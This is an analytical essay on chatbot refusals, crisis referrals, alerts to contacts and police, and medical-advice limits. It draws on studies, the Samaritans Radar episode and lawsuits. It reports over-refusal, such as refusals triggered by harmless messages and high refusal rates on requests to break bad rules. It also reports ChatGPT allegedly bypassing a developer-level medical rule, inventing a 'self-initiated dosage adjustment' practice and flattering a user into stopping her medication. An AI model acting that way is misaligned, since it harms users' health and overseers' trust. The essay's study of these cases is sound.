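The human oversight that Durjava wants could discourage some people from asking about drugs. De Vries and Schaub point out that revealing drug use can affect someone's job, insurance or parental rights, and that many people choose digital tools because they are anonymous. Those with the most to lose may stop asking if a person reads every conversation. Reviewers could instead check the information before release and then audit samples stripped of identifying details, with live help only for users who ask for it. That would catch many factual errors but could miss a conversation going wrong over ten hours, as Nelson's did. People who use drugs could reasonably disagree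 about how much privacy to give up for closer oversight, and a company that wants to give them a say could start by asking them.

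## Chatbot refusals, crisis messages and alerts in conversations about distress

More than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Others talk to chatbots about grief, loneliness or a quarrel. When a conversation looks risky, the chatbot may decline to continue or refer the user to a helpline, or the company may alert another person.

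These protections have different drawbacks for the user. A refusal ends a conversation that the user may be able to have elsewhere. A helpline number has almost no drawback if the chatbot keeps talking, but users often get the number instead of an answer. An alert reveals something the user said in private, and nobody can take it back, so it needs a much stronger justification than the other two.

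### The five phases of a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 who were mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined refusals to include both blunt replies ("I can't help with that") and softer ones that steer the user to another topic.

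In the survey, respondents rated the effects of refusals taken from news reports and Reddit on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to neutral. Respondents thought the effects were worse in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). These ratings were mostly guesses about how refusals affected strangers, and only 13 of the users had received a refusal themselves while seeking support.

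The interviews were more informative. From them, Tang and colleagues divided a refusal into five phases, each with its own possible harm.

| Phase | What can go wrong | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations beforehand | The user comes to rely on a friend who will discuss anything | Explain the limits at the start |
| Trigger | The system mistakes a harmless message for a risky one | Ask what the user means before declining |
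| Wording | The user feels shamed or abandoned | Blame the system's limits, not the user |
| Referral | The suggested help is out of reach or frightening | Offer local options and a choice |
| Aftermath | The user leaves, and nobody repairs the relationship | Check later whether the user found help |

Some of the messages that triggered safeguards had nothing to do with danger. One man remarked that a single drink now tired him more than several had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. A woman thinking about ritual uses of a prayer got the answer "I can't break curses for you." Mistakes like these are hard to defend on any theory of paternalism, because they restrict people without protecting them.

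The wording of a blunt refusal made one user, who manages a disability, feel ashamed. She still preferred blunt refusals to soft ones, because she could at least tell that something she said had set off a filter. Soft refusals were "camouflaged" and made her doubt the rest of the conversation. One professional feared a depressed person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

Chatbots often moralize when they refuse, which makes a refusal harder on someone in distress. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16 models 200 harmful prompts and found that most models usually justified a refusal by calling the request wrong, not by citing their own rules or limits. That may suit someone who wants help threatening another person, but someone who has just admitted to wanting to hurt themselves could easily hear it as blame.

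The study by Tang and colleagues cannot show how often refusals do harm, because the participants were a small group of volunteers and people are more likely to post online about a bad experience than a good one. It does show that a refusal can be correct under a company's policy and still hurt the person it was meant to protect.

### Why users' preferences cannot set the rule

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a company adopting the replies users like best when refusals upset them. The researchers gave each of 480 people eight questions to put to a chatbot, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to rework the jokes to offend people. Participants rated a reply to each question that the researchers had prepared in advance,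 for a total of 3,840 ratings.

Participants rated five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. They preferred full compliance whatever motive they had been given. Partial compliance, which offers general information without usable detail, was the next most popular. It lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

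Because participants' preference was the same for harmless and malicious requests, a company cannot use it to decide which requests to answer. The ratings also measured satisfaction straight after a reply, before any harm could have followed. Sam Nelson, who died after asking ChatGPT about drugs for eighteen months, had also pressed for direct answers. Participants' views on what was ethically appropriate depended heavily on what the chatbot had just done, so a company that followed those views would partly be following opinions its own chatbot had shaped.

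The experiment also provides little evidence about people in distress. The participants played assigned roles, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role. The questions covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy, and nobody was asking for emotional support.

User ratings are better suited to choosing between equally safe replies, and here participants rated partial compliance above a flat refusal. But the partial replies they liked never mentioned that anything had been withheld. Zheng and colleagues call this an "illusion of compliance", and the disabled user in the interviews had complained about something similar. People who don't know an answer is incomplete have no reason to look for the rest. A more honest reply would give the general information and say what it leaves out. The closest equivalent in the experiment, redirection,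 scored lower than partial compliance, so honesty may reduce user satisfaction.

### Helpline referrals

Many refusals end by recommending professional help, and users' reactions depended largely on whether they could get that help. One man Tang and colleagues interviewed, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it "did the right thing". The disabled user avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared that the police would come to do a welfare check. Her fear has some basis, since American crisis lines can trace a caller's location and send the police when staff believe the risk is imminent.

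The man who had mentioned his drink felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could. Professionals mostly supported referrals. They argued that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a model's words, and that a human can at least observe the person. One of them admitted that a phone number alone could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking whether the user would rather call or text.

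Much of this conflict disappears if the chatbot gives a crisis line number and keeps talking. The referral may irritate some users, but they can ignore it, and the irritation is worth it if the number reaches someone who needs it. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws will encourage standard messages that protect the company in court. But a duty to refer does not oblige a company to end the conversation or give everyone the same message.

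### Teaching a model to refuse more kindly

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to build support into the refusal itself. They collected 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence from existing safety tests. They wrote 14 model responses based on established methods such as psychological first aid, and a psychology expert reviewed them. Each response refuses gently, offers a small calming or self-help step, points to outside help and closes with a supportive line.

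The researchers tested this approach on Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model. In one version, they gave the model a long instruction to follow the four-part structure. For comparison, they told the same model only to be a helpful assistant. They scored the replies to 500 prompts.

| Criterion | Generic instruction | PsychoSafe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 90.6% | 96.0% |
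| Uses a psychological method (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 |
| Points to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| Is relevant to the message (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 |

The overall score rose by 20 points, or 28%. A larger AI model from the same Qwen family scored the answers. Barmina and colleagues chose it from three candidates because its scores agreed most closely with those of two human raters, a doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics, who had scored 50 of the answers. The agreement was moderate to substantial, but none of the ratings came from people in distress.

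The scoring criteria also overlap with the instruction given to the model. The researchers told it to point users to outside help, and its higher score for doing so accounts for more than a third of the gain. Without that criterion, the improvement would be about 23%. A response that includes a helpline number gets full marks on this criterion even if the user is afraid to call. The rise in relevance is more encouraging, because a standard crisis message would not produce it.

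The model's refusals became kinder, but the share of safe prompts it refused rose from 12% to 24% on a separate test of prompts that only look dangerous. The researchers also trained a version of the model on the 14 responses. This version referred users to outside help almost every time in the main test, but its replies were less relevant. It sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis, and sometimes mistook a victim or witness for the person planning the violence, so someone who reported being attacked could get advice on controlling their anger.

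Barmina and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of safety or clinical benefit for users. Their work suggests that companies can improve the wording of refusals quite easily, but that deciding when to refuse is harder.

### Samaritans Radar

Alerts have a longer history than chatbots. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity whose volunteers run a crisis helpline, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Samaritans Radar. It scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on offering support.

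The subscribers had agreed to this, but the people whose tweets Radar scanned had not, and nobody told them. One day after the launch, Radar was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to Short's petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014). The charity said it was only giving friends a second chance to see public posts. But as Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* points out, someone with few followers who tweets in the middle of the night can reasonably expect hardly anyone to notice, and Radar made those tweets much more visible.

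Many people with mental health problems used Twitter to support one another, and some said they would censor their tweets or leave. They also feared that stalkers and bullies would subscribe to Samaritans Radar to learn when a target was at their weakest. The petition also said that Radar was discouraging some people from phoning the Samaritans helpline. After the first complaints, Samaritans let individuals opt out, but this didn't help people who had never heard of Radar.

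The charity suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch. In the suspension notice, Joe Ferns, an executive director at the charity, cited serious concerns from people with mental health conditions. Samaritans later apologized, closed the plug-in permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found in a December 2014 letter that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) published the letter in full. Although the tweets were public, the regulator reasoned that people would not expect them to trigger an email from a suicide-prevention charity. It also noted that most of Radar's testers were connected to the project, and that many of them were keen for it to succeed.

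Media reports quoted in the letter suggested that only 4% of the alerts Radar emailed to subscribers were about someone who was really struggling. The regulator had received no complaint that anyone had come to harm, but nine days is too short a time for that to be reassuring. No one measured whether Radar helped anybody. Some people in the charity sector praised the idea, and it might have had a fairer trial if Samaritans had first consulted the people it was meant to protect. *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI-assisted mental health care*, a scholarly review, uses Radar as its example of an innovation that failed because patients and the public were not involved.

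### Alerts to parents, trusted contacts and the police

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that ChatGPT was not bound by the reporting rules that apply to human therapists. If software detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the reviewers see signs of acute distress.

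The alerts work only if a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 have linked their accounts, and are then on by default. Parents could opt out at launch, according to Jackson (2025), *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. A teenager can decline the link or end it later, but the company tells the parent if it is ended. Parents do not see the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. The company also notifies parents if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

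OpenAI introduced a voluntary version for adults in May 2026. A user names one adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notice, which says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. Either person can end the arrangement at any time, according to the company's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

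This design avoids most of what people disliked about Radar, since the user agrees in advance, gets a warning and chooses who is told. Its main weakness is that few people may know about it. NPR's reporter and several other ChatGPT users had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account was not offered it. When she asked the voice version about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

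Users cannot choose whether a company reports them to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In October, Wilkins reported that a Florida woman was facing a felony charge after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas (2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Such reports protect other people, so they fall under Mill's harm principle and are not paternalistic. But a user who hears about the case may not draw that distinction when deciding whether to confide a wish to die.

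OpenAI accepts that a notice may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but its descriptions of the two features include no error rates. Errors would probably be hard to avoid. If 1,000 of every million users were in immediate danger, software that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people in danger and 9,990 who were not. About 8% of its flags would be right.

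Human review can make alerts much more accurate. If reviewers pass on 90% of the genuine cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 810 genuine alerts and about 500 false ones go out, so nearly two in three are right. But reviewers have to read private conversations from almost 10,000 people who are in no immediate danger, and 190 people who are in immediate danger are still missed.

### Whether a crisis suspends competence

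The best argument for overriding someone in a crisis is soft paternalist. On Feinberg's test, acute distress can make a choice less voluntary, and suicide must meet the highest standard of voluntariness because it cannot be undone. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* quotes a letter in which critics of OpenAI wrote that the most acute crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. Someone who gets through those two days can still make every later decision for themselves.

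A crisis can also distort beliefs. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that seriously suicidal people see themselves as a burden to those around them. That belief bears directly on the decision and discourages them from asking for help. If it is false, they are mistaken about a crucial fact, like the walker on Mill's bridge.

This justifies withholding information about suicide methods, as ChatGPT is trained to do, because the delay gives the crisis time to pass. It does not justify refusing to talk, since ending the conversation does nothing to restore a person's judgment and may take away the only company they have that night.

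The argument also applies only to people whose competence is impaired, and distress alone does not show impairment. A person can be grieving, ashamed or furious and still understand the facts and weigh them. A professional in the interviews said that clinicians judge suicide risk step by step, asking whether the person has a plan, intends to act on it and has the means. When software reacts to an alarming phrase, the phrase does not establish any of these things. The users who objected to the parental controls by writing "Treat us like adults" were claiming the presumption of competence that Mill gave to every adult.

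Someone who cannot think clearly about whether to go on living may still judge other things well. They may know that a particular relative will make matters worse, or that a police visit would be dangerous for them. A soft paternalist who overrides their judgment about whether to live has no reason to ignore these other judgments, and should at least ask whom the person would like to hear from.

Choosing in advance answers much of the objection, because people do it while their competence is not in doubt. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal crises. She told NPR that they wanted a contact they could set up "while they were thinking clearly". OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature when it detects distress, which is a much worse time to choose. It would be better to ask everyone when they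 open an account.

A trusted contact is still a weak commitment, since a user can remove the contact in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI could let users choose in advance to delay any removal by 48 hours. This would suit people who know they push others away at their worst. It would be a bad default, because a contact can turn out to be abusive.

Alerts to parents need less justification than alerts about adults, because Mill's principle does not cover children. But they depend on the parent being a safe person to tell. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and cannot end the link without that person finding out. If home is the cause of the distress, an alert may do harm. Letting the teenager name another adult, such as a relative or a school counselor, would keep most of the protection.

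### Fear of being reported

An alert can help only if the person discloses their distress. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that after she has had to report that clients are suicidal, they often tell her, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." She can usually work to regain their trust over the following sessions. A chatbot has no comparable way to regain trust, and the user can close the app or switch to one that sends no alerts.

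Therapists deal with part of this problem by telling new patients what they must report. The same warning from a chatbot would be fairer than silence because people could then decide what to disclose, though it would also put some of them off. A company that hides its alerts might have users tell it more at first, but it would lose their trust as soon as the first cases became public.

How many people alerts could deter from confiding before the harm outweighed the benefit depends on how well alerts work. Suppose that 5% of people in danger accept help when they see only a helpline message, and that an alert raises this to 10%. If 1,000 people in danger confide in a chatbot that sends no alerts, 50 accept help. If the chatbot sends alerts and 810 of the 1,000 trigger one, as in the earlier calculation, about 90 accept help. Alerts would then do more good than harm unless they stopped about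 45% or more of these people from confiding at all.

That threshold is fairly high, which favors alerts, but it doesn't account for the 500 or so people who are the subject of a false alert. It also depends on the assumption that everyone who falls silent is typical. Those with the most to fear from an alert, such as people who have had bad encounters with the police, may be the first to stop talking and the least likely to find help elsewhere. An opt-in system largely avoids this problem, because people who are afraid of alerts can leave them off and keep talking.

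The evidence that alerts silence people comes mainly from what people say they would do, as with Radar, and from clinicians' experience with patients. A company could test whether alerts have this effect by introducing them in some regions before others and comparing how often users mention self-harm. It could also ask users and their contacts, some weeks after an alert, whether the alert was accurate and what happened next. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027. A count of alerts sent would not be enough to judge them, because a system that reaches people in time could send as many as one that mostly frightens their families.

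## A medical-advice limit that users can relax

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died of a seizure in 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine. Unlike Sam Nelson, who asked about taking drugs to get high, Wan had a doctor and a prescription, and wanted help going against the doctor's orders.

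### What the Wan family alleges

Wan's medicine became less effective around 2021, and she began having seizures almost every day, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*. She took disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home because she feared having a seizure in public. By 2025, she and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week in Chinese, and she told it she saw it as a friend.

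ChatGPT helped her write to her doctor to ask for a lower dose of an antidepressant, and suggested that she could "start microdosing". She asked whether the two of them could cut the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT reportedly answered "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told The New York Times, which first reported the case, that they had never heard of the term.

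That exchange seems to have been about the antidepressant, whereas the claim about her death concerns lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she went from 400 milligrams a day to none. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT designed the schedule for stopping the drug and was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

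No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to Wan's death. The claim is plausible because stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures. But she was already having them almost daily, so the court may have to decide whether she would have died anyway. The quoted messages are evidence of what ChatGPT told her, but they are weaker evidence of why she died.

OpenAI has faced similar suits. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. This statement of purpose does not explain why the chatbot would tell a patient to bypass her doctor.

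Winters says he received bad advice, and nothing suggests that he asked ChatGPT to drop a protection. David Rosenthal's suit is closer to the Wans'. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. Like Wan, Rosenthal made part of the decision himself, which makes it harder to say what the company owed them.

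### Who can change which rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow. The October 2025 edition gives each rule one of five levels of authority. A "developer" is a business or person who builds an app on OpenAI's models. Anthropic calls the same party an "operator".

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any instruction | No help with catastrophic harm |
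| System | OpenAI only | Different rules for teenagers |
| Developer | The developer of the app | Give information, but not regulated advice |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly | Support people who discuss their mental health |
| Guideline | The user, even by implication | Avoid swearing, unless asked to talk like a pirate |

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the developer and user examples, which come from the February 2025 edition. "Regulated advice" is the kind that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers need a license to give. The same edition also had stricter rules against encouraging self-harm, which a user could not lift.

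The limit on medical advice was therefore one level above what users controlled. Developers were allowed to relax it, for instance in an app for hospital staff, but ChatGPT users such as Wan were not. If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT relaxed it for Wan anyway. A user could loosen the limit this way without learning that it existed. OpenAI admits in the Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

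OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, two days after the Wans sued. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the levels of authority stayed essentially the same and that users can still override user-level rules. Mowshowitz also found that the description of what root rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. OpenAI changed some defaults too, so the rule on medical advice may no longer have the same level of authority as in early 2025.

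Some of OpenAI's new wording addresses paternalism directly, warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think, and it may raise these points with them. But it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is close to what Mill recommended in his bridge example for cases where the danger is uncertain.

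Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leaves more to the model's judgment. The January 2026 version has a short list of absolute prohibitions, on matters like weapons of mass destruction, and none of them concerns a danger only to the user. Operators can widen or narrow Claude's behavior within Anthropic's policies, and users can adjust it within the limits operators set. For example, a user may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to err on the side of autonomy.

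OpenAI's medical rule depends on the kind of advice, while Anthropic's guidance depends on who bears the risk. Anthropic's approach fits the arguments about paternalism better, since Mill and Feinberg also ask who would be harmed. A reviewer can check OpenAI's rule more easily, because it is simpler to spot a dosing schedule in a reply than to judge whether the reply gave autonomy the right weight.

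### Reducing a medicine without telling the doctor

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that she wants to take less of a prescribed medicine and does not want her doctor to know.

None of OpenAI's absolute prohibitions clearly applies. Taking less of her own medicine is legal, and wanting fewer side effects is different from wanting to hurt herself. A hint that she wanted to die would change that. If she were 15, OpenAI's rules for teenagers would apply. For an adult using ChatGPT, the next rule to consider is the one on regulated advice. Under the 2025 wording, the model could explain what the medicine does and why some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, but it could not write her a schedule for cutting down. Under the October 2026 guidance, it would point out what she may have overlooked and leave the decision to her.

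Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would first consider where the conversation was happening, because a shopping assistant has little reason to discuss prescriptions. In a general-purpose app, it would lean toward her autonomy and might well explain how doctors usually reduce the dose of that kind of medicine. That goes further than OpenAI's wording allowed. But this preference for autonomy applies only when the danger is to the user alone. If the medicine prevents seizures and she drives, other people are at risk too. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest and to care about users' long-term well-being, so Claude can respect her decision without agreeing with it.

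Neither document supports the reported reply to Wan, because both companies require honesty and ChatGPT apparently described a medical practice that does not exist. A better reply would have asked which medicine she meant and what was wrong with it. It would also have warned her that a doctor who believes a patient is taking the full dose may blame new symptoms on the illness, then raise the dose or add another drug. Someone who does not want to face her doctor could ask a pharmacist, which protects her from the worst mistakes. A flat refusal would also be a poor reply, since she might then stop the medicine all at once.

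### When switching off a protection counts as consent

If OpenAI did let users lift the limit, their waiver would change what the company may do only if they really consented. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to the operation, but not on one who signed the form without knowing what it was for. On Feinberg's test, the larger and more permanent the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be to count as "voluntary enough". A user should therefore be able to switch off a reminder to see a doctor far more easily than a rule against designing withdrawal schedules.

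Users need to know what they are giving up. They can't learn this from a switch labeled "fewer health warnings", because turning it on could be harmless for someone with hay fever and deadly for someone with epilepsy. A waiver for one medicine that states its main risks would be much better evidence of consent than a general waiver. Wan got some of her information from ChatGPT, and part of it was apparently false. If she relied on its claim that some doctors tacitly permit what she was planning, she was mistaken about a relevant fact.

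Competence is harder for software to judge. Neither epilepsy nor disagreeing with a doctor makes someone incompetent. Under England's Mental Capacity Act (2005), an unwise decision is not in itself evidence of incapacity. However, reducing a medicine can affect the person's mind. ChatGPT reportedly told Wan that even if "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere". Those symptoms were a reason to check whether she still understood the risk and wanted to go on, since consent given in the first week of a long withdrawal is little evidence that the person still consents in the fifth.

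Wan was also under pressure, because Amazon had laid her off in late 2025 and she was desperate for a job that would let her stay in the country. Like a rider's need to pay the rent, this kind of pressure does not by itself invalidate consent. Consent is weaker when the pressure comes from the party that wants the waiver. If a company made the protected version of its chatbot so tiresome that people switched the protection off to get an ordinary answer, their consent would mean little.

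People can usually withdraw consent, but this helps most when the harm is also reversible. A user could switch a protection back on in seconds, but her body might take longer to recover. If she has been off lamotrigine for long enough, doctors will normally restart her at a low dose, because returning straight to the full dose increases the risk of a dangerous rash. She may therefore go weeks without proper protection against seizures.

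Because a chatbot can persuade its users, letting them waive a safeguard raises a problem that an ordinary consent form does not. Wan was talking to ChatGPT more than 200 times a day, and it reportedly told her that the method suited "patients like you, who are highly cognitively sensitive". A person in her position would be taking the chatbot's advice on whether to drop a safeguard that restrains the chatbot. OpenAI had promised that personalization in ChatGPT would never override anything stronger than a guideline. Flattering a user into believing she is an exception comes close to breaking that promise, even if nobody changes a setting.

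One remedy would be to move the waiver out of the conversation and onto a separate page, with fixed wording that a clinician had approved. The chatbot could not suggest the waiver or argue for it. The company could also add a day's delay for dangerous medicines and have the waiver expire after a month. This would annoy people who know their condition well, including some who have managed it for decades. But it would take most of them only a few minutes a month, and a burden that small easily meets Arneson's demand for proportion when a mistake could be fatal.

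Even valid consent removes only the reasons for the limit that concern the user. OpenAI's stated goals in the 2025 Spec include protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", and users cannot waive that interest for it. A patient's agreement also does not generally make it lawful to practice medicine without a license. But a user who waives the limit does not undercut other users the way a driver who gives up a minimum wage undercuts other drivers, so the strongest reason for making drivers' rights unwaivable does not apply here.

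### The right to refuse treatment

Competent adults may refuse medical treatment, even treatment that keeps them alive. Wan was free to stop taking lamotrigine, and neither her doctor nor OpenAI could have made her continue. Some may conclude that a chatbot should help people do what they have a right to do.

In one English case, a patient's right to have treatment stopped did not determine which doctor had to stop it. Ms B, who was paralyzed from the neck down and depended on a ventilator, wanted her doctors to switch it off. In 2002 the High Court held that she was competent to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully by keeping the ventilator on. Her doctors were unwilling to switch it off themselves, and she moved to another hospital, where staff switched it off.

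The right to refuse treatment protects a person's body from interference, but a claim to someone else's help needs a separate basis, such as a contract or a professional duty. The US Supreme Court relied on a related distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), where it held that New York could let patients refuse life-saving treatment while banning assisted suicide. If a chatbot declines to write a withdrawal schedule, the user still has the right to stop taking her medicine.

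Yet doctors who disagree with a patient's refusal normally stay involved. They explain the dangers, and if the patient is determined to stop, they try to make stopping safer. This duty comes from their relationship with the patient. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is meant to replace a professional, but the Wans allege that it was in effect practicing medicine. If a court agreed with the Wans, OpenAI would find it hard to claim a doctor's freedom to advise without also accepting a doctor's duty of care.

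Whether anyone else can help matters too. Ms B had another hospital to go to. A user with a doctor and a pharmacist loses little when a chatbot declines to plan her doses, but someone who cannot afford an appointment may have nobody else to ask. That person has a stronger moral claim to general information about stopping safely, but still no claim to a personal schedule from a system that cannot examine her or check her blood.

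### Age prediction and adult settings

Companies have so far paid more attention to users' age than to the other conditions of consent. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives age as a reason for varying system rules, which users cannot change. In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). It clarified its guidance on teenagers' relationships with chatbots in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

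Many teenagers will not give their real age, so in January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages from signals such as how old an account is and when it is active. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age, for instance with a selfie. Altman had said in October 2025 that the company wanted to treat adults like adults and would allow verified adults more, including erotica, but it postponed this change more than once. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and in the constitution it tells the model to take seriously any signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to guess at age from weak evidence.

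Age prediction can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose one user in ten is a minor and the system classes 5% of adults as minors, a rate invented for this example. Out of a million users, 12,000 minors would get the adult rules and 45,000 adults would get the teenage ones. About a third of the people under the teenage rules would be adults. If OpenAI set the system to class more users as minors, fewer minors would get the adult rules, but more adults would have to send in a selfie.

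If the system treats a minor as an adult, the minor may receive advice that even Mill would have let a company withhold. An adult treated as a minor loses some freedom and must give up some privacy to regain it. The harm to the adult is usually smaller, which favors caution, unless the adult has good reason to avoid linking their face to a medical question.

Even a perfect age check would not have protected Wan, who was 31. Age is a reasonable test of who may have a permission at all, but it doesn't show whether an adult understands a particular drug or is thinking clearly at the time. If an adult setting relaxed the medical limit for everyone over 18, it would treat being over 18 as consent to every risk the chatbot might later discuss.

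Developers can also decide who gets fuller answers based on the setting. In November 2026 OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare apps that can search a medical index and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A hospital that builds such an app knows who its staff are and can take responsibility for how they use it. A patient at home would benefit only if a clinic offered her the app.

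### Whether models weigh a rule's legitimacy

Some users who want a limit relaxed think the rule is bad or should not apply to them, and do not see themselves as waiving a protection. A model could in principle judge their objection to the rule on its merits. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models do this when someone asks for help breaking a rule.

The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In some, which served as a control, the rule was sound. In the others there was a good reason to break it: the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, its content was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a strong case for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, employers, families and algorithmic systems. Automated checks removed requests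 in which the injustice was debatable or the method of evasion, such as forgery, was itself objectionable. Two reviewers passed 98% of a sample of 200.

Pattison and colleagues sent each request to 18 configurations of models from seven families. They had GPT-5.4, itself one of the tested models, classify the replies without telling it which model had written each one. Models gave no usable help in 75.4% of 19,430 replies about rules that there was good reason to break. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of requests to break sound rules, so whether a rule was sound made some difference. Dangerous knowledge explains only part of the pattern, because models still withheld help 59.6% of the time when a request required none.

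Many models evidently detected the problem with the rule. In 57.5% of all replies and more than half of refusals, they discussed whether the rule should be followed. But human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 counted such discussions too readily, so the true figures are probably lower.

Models that helped more often were not necessarily better at telling bad rules from sound ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to break bad rules and 33.5% of requests to break sound ones. That gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly wider than the average of about 20. But Grok 4 was less than twice as likely to help when the rule was bad, whereas the models overall were nearly six times as likely. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests to break bad rules. Claude and Gemini models were best at telling the two kinds of rules apart, though none often helped break bad rules while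 rarely helping break sound ones.

The count of refusals includes "deflections", in which a model offered sympathy, general information or a legal route but did not help the user break the rule. That may fail someone who wants to go behind a landlord's back, but for a patient who wants to cut her pills in secret, information and a route to a pharmacist may be the best help. Models also mentioned a separate harm, such as a physical danger, in about 70% of the replies that did not help. Pattison and colleagues think their method overcounted these mentions, but a model that cites a real danger is doing more than obeying a rule. The 75% figure is therefore not the rate at which chatbots wrongly refuse medical requests, which the study did not set out to measure.

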